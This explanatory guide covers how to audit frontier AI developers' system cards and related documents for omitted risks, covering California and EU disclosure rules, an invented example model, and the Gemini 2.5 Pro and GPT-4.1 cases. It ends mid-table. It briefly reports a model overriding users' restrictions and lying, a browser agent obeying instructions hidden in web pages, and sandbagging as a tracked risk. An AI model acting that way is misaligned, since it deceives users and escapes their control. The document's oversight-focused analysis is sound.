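# How to find the risks that a frontier AI developer's release documents leave out

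## What developers publish at a release, and what counts as an omission

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A company that releases one usually also publishes a system card, a document that describes what the model can do, which safety tests the company ran, which safeguards it added and which problems it knows about. Some companies use the older name, model card. Regulators, researchers, journalists and business customers rely on these documents because few of them can test a model before its release.

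The company that writes the card also built the model and wants people to use it. It decides which risks to discuss and how much of each test to report, within limits that California and the European Union have only recently set. An outside reader therefore has to check what the company wrote and work out what it left out.

### From the model card to a set of documents

The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. Its nine sections would include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper was mainly concerned with uneven performance across groups of people. One of its two example cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs, which wrongly labelled older men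 as smiling more often than it did other groups. The other covered a program that scores online comments for toxicity, whose first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Mitchell and colleagues meant the model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. The card did not include the review. Much of what developers have added since then is parts of that review, written up for outsiders and spread over several documents.

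The safety framework, a company's standing policy on severe risks, is the oldest of these companion documents. In it, the company names the risks it tracks, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards) and lists those safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework in September 2023, and according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have followed. A framework covers many releases and changes on its own schedule. Anthropic's (2026) online version history lists four versions between February and May 2026, so a reader has to check which one applied on the day of a release.

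Risk reports are newer and rarer. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each covers all the models Anthropic offers publicly on a given date, plus certain models that only its own staff use. It explains how the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards relate to each other, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. These reports don't come out with each new model, so the argument for a model's safety may rest on a report that is several months old. However, Anthropic promises a separate analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.

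Companies also write governance frameworks, which explain how they meet particular laws. OpenAI published one in May 2026 and said in the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that serves legal requirements and its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy. A company's two documents can differ in substance. In a footnote to the voluntary policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense, while California's statute defines the term with numerical thresholds.

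A release's disclosure set is all the public documents relevant to it: the system card and any later additions, the frameworks, the risk report, the launch post and any documents required by law.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) had reported it would. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one.

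For most developers, the report only has to give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact the company. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own framework. A developer can put all of this in a system card instead of a separate document.

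Under the statute, a large developer has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework, so a risk that the framework leaves out creates no duty to report. The developer also states in that framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A reader who finds no report for an updated model should check that criterion before concluding that the developer skipped one. The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the developer to send summaries of risks from internal use to a state office.

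The European Union asks developers for far more, but most of it stays out of public view. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training reaches 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, and that the rules have applied since August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting a year later.

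Under Commitment 7 of the Code, whose text stands in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The full report has to contain:

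- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the method, the scoring and, where it applies, a comparison with human performance;
- an account of elicitation, the effort testers made to draw out the most the model can do;
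- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none;
- a high-level description of how the company means to develop the model over the following six months.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed nine headings in 2018 to help buyers judge whether a model suited their purpose. The task has changed a great deal since then, because this list gives the AI Office enough information to dispute a developer's decision to release a model.

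The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but the public receives much less. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, the company publishes a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. If the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, the company need not publish a summary at all, so a company that publishes nothing may still be complying fully.

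The documents' names add some confusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as one document under two names, and says that the company also publishes details of the assessments in system cards or other reporting at launch. New laws may soon add more names. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists New York and Illinois as states that have advanced their own frontier safety legislation.

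### Six kinds of omission

An omission is a risk, test, scope or reason that a reader needs in order to judge a release and that is missing from the whole disclosure set. A test missing from the system card is not an omission if the latest risk report includes it, even if it is hard to find. Missing information that the reader doesn't need is not an omission either. For example, Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include citation details, but leaving these out doesn't affect anyone's assessment of the model's safety.

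Omissions come in six kinds. The examples below all concern Tarn 2, a model from an invented company called Corvane.

1. *No document.* The company releases a model, or a substantially changed version, and publishes no account of its risks. Corvane puts Tarn 2 into its phone app with a launch post about speed and price, and no system card follows.

2. *Risk not named.* The company publishes a card in which a relevant risk never appears, even to be dismissed. Corvane discusses weapons and hacking at length. Campaign consultants are among its largest customers, yet the card has no word on political persuasion.

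3. *Part of the system out of scope.* The company names the risk and tests for it, but on something other than what people will use. Corvane tests Tarn 2 as a text-only chatbot and sells it with a web browser and access to the user's email.

4. *Claim without evidence.* The company states a conclusion and reports no test behind it. Corvane writes that Tarn 2 "gives no meaningful help" to someone making a chemical weapon, and the subject ends there.

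5. *Evidence without reasoning.* The company reports a result and does not explain what it means for the risk. Tarn 2 answers 61% of a set of virology questions correctly, and Corvane calls the risk low. A reader cannot tell what an expert would score, or whether 80% would have changed the decision.

6. *Wording too vague to check.* The company makes a statement that no later finding could contradict. Corvane says it "worked extensively with outside experts" without saying who they were, how long they had, or which version of the model they saw.

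The kinds of omission appear roughly in the order a reader would check for them, because if a company never names a risk, the reader has no evidence about it to examine. A reader can spot a bare claim or an unexplained score in the card itself, but the search for unnamed risks has to start from a list drawn up by someone other than the developer.

A developer can omit something without breaking a rule. Corvane could make the second, fourth and fifth kinds of omission and still satisfy California's statute, which requires summaries and leaves the choice of assessments largely to the developer's framework.

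### When silence is legitimate

Developers should keep some information private. Publishing a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or the exact steps at which a model improved a plan for making a pathogen, would make it available to anyone who wants it. California allows redactions that are necessary to protect public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. Anthropic lists public safety, legal obligations, intellectual property and personal privacy among its own grounds for redaction, and says the list is not complete.

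Trade secrets have been an accepted reason for leaving information out since model cards were first proposed. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies should not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in a card, and they accepted that training data might be confidential too. But they said a company that could not describe its training data should still give basic details of how that data was distributed across groups. The same approach works for frontier models. Corvane can withhold the questions in its virology test and still say that the test exists, how many questions it has and how experts scored.

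A developer may also leave out a risk that its model cannot pose, such as bioweapons for a small program that transcribes speech. This defence is harder to use for a general-purpose model, because the claim that it cannot do something is itself a finding, and explaining it takes only a sentence. OpenAI gives such an explanation for nuclear weapons in its governance framework, saying that the necessary knowledge is largely classified, the materials are hard to obtain, and the company cannot fully study the question outside a classified setting. Readers can then judge how strong those reasons are. Mitchell and colleagues similarly asked developers to note when they had considered risks that they could not pin down and that remained unknown.

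So in practice, it usually matters most whether the developer marked the gap. California requires developers to describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind it permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in a risk report, but warns that its justifications will often be very high-level. Measure 10.2 of the EU Code contains no such requirement for public summaries, so their readers cannot distinguish a test that the company removed from one that it never ran.

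A company can mark what it has removed from a document and still have removed too much. Anthropic calls a risk report "significantly redacted" when a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. That is a good test for any company's documents, but Anthropic applies it more narrowly. Its leadership or its oversight trust decides whether a report is significantly redacted, and such a report automatically triggers a full outside review only if it also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In other cases, the policy requires Anthropic to arrange an outside review only if the trust requests one, and that review may be private.

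### Why an omission proves neither danger nor bad faith

Most of the reasons for a gap are mundane. The company may have run the test, found nothing and decided the result wasn't worth including. It may have sent the result to the AI Office but cut it from the summary, or be saving the analysis for the next risk report. Sometimes people are in a hurry. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. An internal report had already recorded the elicitation problem. Companies often know more about the limits of their tests than they publish, and what they know can be reassuring or worrying.

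How much a reader should infer from a developer's silence depends on how often the developer would be silent even if nothing were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that Tarn 2 has a serious problem. If Corvane rarely reports on that subject, and would say nothing 90% of the time when there is a problem and 60% of the time when there is none, its silence raises the estimate only to about 7%. If Corvane normally does report on it, and would say nothing 60% of the time when there is a problem and 10% of the time when there is none, its silence raises the estimate to about 24%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but silence is stronger evidence of a problem when it would be unusual for a safe model. A reader therefore has more reason to ask a company about a test that appeared in its last two system cards and is missing from the third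 than about a test that no developer has ever reported.

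## Gathering the documents and establishing what they cover

To say that a system card leaves something out, a reader has to know which model the card describes and which other documents might contain the missing part. Checking this is mostly clerical work, but it is easy to get wrong because companies reuse model names and edit documents after publishing them.

### The version, the tier and the date

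The first thing to record is the exact version of the model. In the spring of 2025, Google released several models called Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a model card revised after the May version came out, states in a footnote that the company had renamed the earlier "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and given the old name, with "(05-06)" added, to the newer model. A test result for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in an April document may therefore concern a different model from a result under the same name in May. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* is an entry for another preview, from June.

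The second thing is the tier, meaning which form of the model a customer gets. *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's card for that model by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), notes that the more expensive GPT-5.5-Pro uses the same underlying model with far more computing power. OpenAI tested the Pro tier separately only where it thought the difference mattered. Mowshowitz thought this was fine in most cases. A reader should still mark which tier each result comes from. For its next release, OpenAI published one card for three models of different sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, so each result in that card needs a model's name beside it.

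The release date can be hard to establish because many releases have several. When thezvi reviewed the three-model card in *GPT-5.6*, only customers approved by the White House could use the models. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos while it was giving the model only to cybersecurity firms, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*. It makes sense to record the first day anyone outside the company had access, then the day of each expansion. Staff have often used the model for some time before outsiders get access. Companies' release notes help establish these dates. For example, one entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is headed "GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT (March 5, 2026)", which gives the version, the product and the date.

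### Collecting the documents and saving copies

The documents in a disclosure set are rarely in one place. The launch post usually links to the system card, but the safety framework and the risk report tend to have their own pages, and details about tools and access are often in help pages or developer instructions. A reader should collect all of these and check whether the company also keeps an updated page of test results.

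Each document needs a saved copy with the date of saving, because the company's own page may not show when the document first appeared. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists about fifty cards and gives one "published or updated" date for each. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, but the first card came out ten weeks earlier. Another website kept a copy of that card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which is dated April 16. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon reads "Updated 13 October 2026", which doesn't show whether Google published the card that day or revised an older one.

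It's worth downloading everything again a few weeks later and comparing the copies. Many edits are trivial. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, mentioned "robust Safety metrics" in June, and the "S" was lowercase by the sixth version, dated December 19. But a company can add a missing test or rename a model, as Google did in its footnote. The notes should therefore keep what was public on the day of release separate from what is public now. A company that fills a gap after two months deserves credit, but people who started using the model in the meantime had to decide without the information.

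### Recording what each document covers

For every document, the reader then notes which version the company tested, in which product, with which tools and at which level of access. Suppose Corvane, the invented company from the previous section, tested Tarn 2 only as a text-only chatbot and sells it in four forms. The record might look like this:

| Product | Tools | Who can use it | Tests run on this set-up |
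|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app, free | Web search | Anyone | None found |
| Phone app, paid | Web browser, user's email | Subscribers | None found |
| Developer interface, text only | None | Paying developers | Virology, hacking and refusals |
| Developer interface, with tools | Whatever the developer connects | Paying developers | None found |

The tests in Corvane's card match only one of the four products people can buy, even if the card is long and careful. Some of the results probably apply to the other three, but that needs a separate argument, and the reader should note whether Corvane makes it.

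Writing "none found" distinguishes a failed search from a confirmed absence. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of AI products that act for their users, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, "None" where they had confirmed that the thing did not exist, and "Not applicable" where the question made no sense for the product. Leaving the cell blank in all three cases would make them impossible to tell apart later.

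According to Arab 48's Arabic news report *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), researchers at the firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, from 2021 to September 15, 2026. They recorded each release's public date, its licence and whether the company had made the model's weights available. A safety result had to be a number or a substantive conclusion about that particular release. The researchers did not count general statements that a company tests for safety, and they did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions. They found results for 31 releases (3.6%), and the company had published them by launch for only nine.

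That figure depends heavily on the counting rule. A company that releases one model in ten sizes and thoroughly tests only the largest would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, since companies name versions and sizes differently, and said that finding no result does not prove there was no test. The 3.6% is a fair measure of how often an outsider could check a release by name, but a much weaker measure of how much testing the companies did.

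### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card at the time. In the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with three promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct under which developers should publicly report capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and any role governments or other outsiders played in them, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets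 out of proportion to the public benefit.

On April 2, Google told the magazine that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The six-page card appeared two weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In the card, Google said its policy was to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

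Google's defence has some merit, because none of the passages Nolan and Kahn quoted from the commitments sets a deadline, and Google was still calling the model a preview. But the public could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google said it was making the model widely available to American college students. If the duty to report begins only when a company stops calling a model a preview, the company can delay reporting for as long as it likes.

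Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested that the card contained so little because Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to hold back results until the full release. The policy in the card fits the second explanation better. But Bankston also noted that the card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions, so an outsider had little evidence beyond Google's own statement that the testing was complete.

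The longer report came in late June, which Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described as months after the release of the full version. Nolan seems to be counting the March preview as the full version, since Google issued another preview in June. The same article reported an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, who asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name outside testers with the dates of their tests. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been among those checking Gemini 2.5, a question it had not answered in April. This reply came in a press statement five months after launch, and it belongs in the reader's notes with its date and source.

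Bankston also worried that one report per model family would leave specialised versions without their own results. Google has since published separate cards for at least two of these versions, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This partly addresses the worry, although a separate card may not contain separate tests.

### GPT-4.1: no card, with a reason

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would publish no system card for it because it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan reported the company's reasoning that its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report for those two models. When CyberScoop asked for more detail for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to two documents. One was the Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on new or updated deployments with a plausible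 chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address. The other was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would give priority in safety testing to models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

This is a reasonable argument for the most severe risks. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything relevant to making a weapon, and o3 is below the threshold, then GPT-4.1 should be below it too. But OpenAI claimed only that o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks, not that they were better at everything relevant. It also advertised GPT-4.1 mainly by comparing it with an older model, GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Most business customers would be switching from GPT-4o, and they had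 no document describing how the new model's safety differed.

SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not fix this. Rewriting the instructions from scratch helped, but took four to five hours. The test covered one chatbot, was run by a firm with a commercial interest in the result, and has no bearing on weapons or other catastrophic risks. It does show that a model clearly behind the frontier can still behave differently enough to cause its customers unexpected problems.

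Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the narrower complaint that OpenAI should have stated more clearly that it had backed off its commitment to test fine-tuned models. He accepted that people can disagree about whether a developer needs to run those tests, and he thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it on paper and ignore it.

OpenAI later made GPT-4.1 available to paying ChatGPT users and replaced the app's previous small model with GPT-4.1 mini. Around that time, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often. A reader auditing GPT-4.1 should look for its scores there, and note when each one appeared and which version of the model it belongs to. The original entry in the notes would remain "no system card, reason given".

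### Why a model's card does not cover an agent

An AI agent is a product in which a model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's customer database. Staufer and colleagues published their index of such products in February 2026, and a peer-reviewed version followed in June. They started from 95 candidates and kept 30 that were public, general-purpose, able to act with little supervision, and either widely used or made by a prominent developer.

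Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, on matters ranging from price to outside testing. Each expert took particular fields across all the agents, which kept the coding consistent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They used only public information and what developers told them, and ran no tests themselves. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and just four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

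In February, University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that 198 of the AI Agent Index's 1,350 fields had no public information. The index's current home page gives 227, or about 17%. Gaps were more common in the fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 (56%) were empty. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

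The index also lists only those four as having agent-specific system cards, which may be generous. Its entry for Claude Code relies on a section about agentic misuse in the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues write that only two systems, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card. So the count is two or four, depending on whether a section of a model's card counts as an agent-specific card.

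Much of an agent's behaviour comes from the parts added to the model. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a web browser that carries out tasks by itself. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that other attacks could extract data from services the user had connected. Testing the underlying model in a plain chat window could not have found either problem, because it would have involved no web page or connected service. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself, although Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks.

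Permissions matter too. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command, but the user can switch on automatic approval. A test in which the user must approve these actions gives little evidence of what happens when approval is automatic.

The agent and the model also often come from different companies. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide what each agent may do and whether it needs approval. OpenAI can't describe those choices in a system card, because it doesn't make them. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results.

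A model's card is still useful to someone auditing an AI agent. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every product built on it may inherit that ability. Almost all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few thorough model cards would inform readers about a large share of the market. The auditor should record each model-level result beside the agent it may apply to, and note that nobody has tested for it in that agent.

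### Why page count is a poor measure

Readers can easily put too much weight on a card's length. In 2025, critics treated Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-page card as a sign of retreat and made similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as short. The cards from 2026 also vary widely in length. thezvi called Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 "giant doorstops" and, after reading them, found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy". He called the GPT-5.6 card a light read by his standards.

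Part of thezvi's complaint about GPT-5.5 was that he was not confident the tests in its card would catch a new alignment problem or a new dangerous capability. A short card has less room for such tests, but it can still be candid. The short GPT-5.6 card lacked the alignment and welfare studies he would expect from Anthropic, yet he could see from OpenAI's own results that Sol tended to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. OpenAI published these results even though companies have every reason to leave out such findings.

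Page counts are also hard to compare. The GPT-5.6 card covers three models, while many cards cover one. The Mythos card has sections on general capabilities and on people's impressions of the model, which add pages but little about risk. Google kept its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card short partly because it planned to put the detail in a technical report. Counting only the card underestimates what Google eventually published, but including the report overestimates what users had in April. Some documents are web pages and have no fixed page count.

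The record of products and tools is a better measure of coverage than length. For Tarn 2, it showed tests on one set-up out of four, and Corvane could add a hundred pages on virology without changing that. Length is more useful for comparing successive cards from the same developer, provided that the counts come from saved copies and cover the same subject. If a company gave a risk ten pages in its last card and half a page in this one, the reader should find out whether the tests were dropped or moved to another document.

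## Choosing a list of risks to compare against and scoring coverage

The reference list, which is the list of risks the reader compares the documents against, has to come from outside the system card. If the reader takes the list from the card itself, the card will always look complete. For example, Corvane, the invented developer of Tarn 2, writes about weapons and hacking, and a reader who checks only how well it dealt with those two risks will never ask about political persuasion.

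The developer's safety framework is not enough on its own as the list of risks to compare against. The same company wrote both the framework and the release documents, so a risk left out of the framework will often be left out of the release documents too.

It helps to write the list of risks, with a reason for each, before reading the card, because a reader who starts with the card will notice some gaps by chance and may then choose a list that makes those gaps look important. The list and reasons also give the developer something specific to dispute.

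### Lists that apply to any release

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most useful short list. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

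A reader can fairly expect a signatory's documents to address all four specified risks, although the company may have given its full assessment only to the AI Office. The five wider types are harder to use because a heading like "society as a whole" could cover job losses, damaged elections or almost anything else. But a reader can cite them to justify adding a risk that the four leave out.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. In the text of SB 53 kept by AGORA, a risk counts only if the harm would come from a frontier model doing one of these things:

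- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition's wording about human oversight excludes many cases, apparently including a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step while a model writes the code. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model.

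The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy is the longest of the common lists. Its compilers took 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The categories include discrimination, privacy, fraud, unemployment, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

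Some of the 24 risks are not properties of a model. For example, Corvane can't test Tarn 2 for "competitive dynamics", the risk that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. A reader can leave such a row out and note why, or replace it with a question Corvane could answer, such as whether a rival's launch shortened the testing period.

Other rows need splitting. MIT's "weapons and cyberattacks" row covers malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so a good hacking test could make the whole row look covered. The row also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues explain that the weapons row is for people deliberately misusing AI, while the capabilities row also includes accidents and misaligned systems. They accept, though, that a model helping someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

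### Lists particular to the release

The developer's own earlier documents are a good source of rows, because the company can hardly object that a risk is irrelevant if it used to report on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 15, 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also has five research categories, which OpenAI thought might lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These are:

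- acting autonomously over long periods;
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use;
- replicating itself and surviving without human help;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI committed to sharing summaries of its findings on these five where feasible, so a reader of a later OpenAI card can look for all eight categories. It's best to use every past version of a framework, since companies remove risks as well as add them. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its terms of service and monitoring in the same 2025 revision.

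Documents that a company writes for legal purposes may add little to a list of risks taken from the law itself. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines systemic risk as including foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. That is very close to the wording of California's statute, so the two sources give mostly the same list.

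The launch post is the other source of risks for the list, since each ability it advertises suggests a way for the model to do harm. If Corvane says that Tarn 2 can manage a user's email, the list needs a row for strangers who take control of the model by sending messages with hidden instructions. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the "most advanced models for coding and knowledge work", which suggests rows for insecure code and hidden errors in office work. It also quotes OpenAI calling GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model". A claim like that needs a row too, since a reader can ask which earlier models OpenAI compared it with and on what tests.

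| List | What is on it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, specified risks | Four risks | Discrimination, privacy, jobs, dependence on chatbots |
| EU Code, wider types | Five broad headings | Definite risks to check |
| SB 53 | Three kinds of conduct by a model | Harm that is gradual, spread out or neither physical nor financial |
| MIT taxonomy | 24 categories | Distinctions within a category |
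| Developer's earlier documents | Varies | Risks the company never considered |
| Launch claims | Varies | Abilities the company doesn't advertise |

A reasonable procedure is to start with the EU's four risks, go through the MIT categories for anything this model could plausibly cause, add rows from the last two lists, and merge the duplicates.

### What experts think of the 24 risks

When the list is long, a reviewer has to decide which risks the developer should address. The best available survey on this is by Saeri and colleagues, who ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of its 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, completed all three.

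The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and power centralisation (18.0%). When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Three of those five (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation)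 appear in neither California's definition nor the EU's four specified risks.

These percentages are hard to take literally. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. They also say that 10% is just a convenient reference level. MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a heading that 18 risks "carry" such a probability, which is a stronger claim than a survey of opinion can support.

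The choice of experts probably raised the figures. Participants were specialists in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated the areas they worked on. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far stricter definition of catastrophe (at least 800 million deaths), which may explain much of the difference.

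Another problem is deciding what counts as harm from AI. Slattery (2026), a co-author of the study, announced it in a forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

The study is still useful in an audit as evidence that many specialists take a risk seriously enough to expect a developer to address it. It supports putting power centralisation on the reference list, but it doesn't show how likely Tarn 2 is to contribute to that risk.

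### How a severity floor removes risks

Frameworks and laws usually have a severity floor, a minimum amount of harm that a risk must threaten before it counts. In California, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property losses. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its floor at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Delphi study's floor for deaths is far higher, at 1 million, but its financial floor is lower than OpenAI's, so a loss of $150 billion would count as a catastrophe in the study but not under OpenAI's framework.

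The effect is easiest to see with some invented events. The last column gives the level on the Delphi study's five-level scale.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Delphi scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 5,000 people | Counts | Counts | Severe |
| A model acting without oversight attacks a hospital network and 80 people die | Counts | Too few deaths | Substantial |
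| Criminals use a model in many separate scams that cost victims $3 billion | No single incident | Too little damage | Severe |
| Over a year, 60 users die by suicide after a chatbot encouraged them | No single incident | Too few deaths | Substantial |
| Chatbots change the result of a national election by persuading voters | No deaths or property damage | No deaths or economic damage | Minor or higher |

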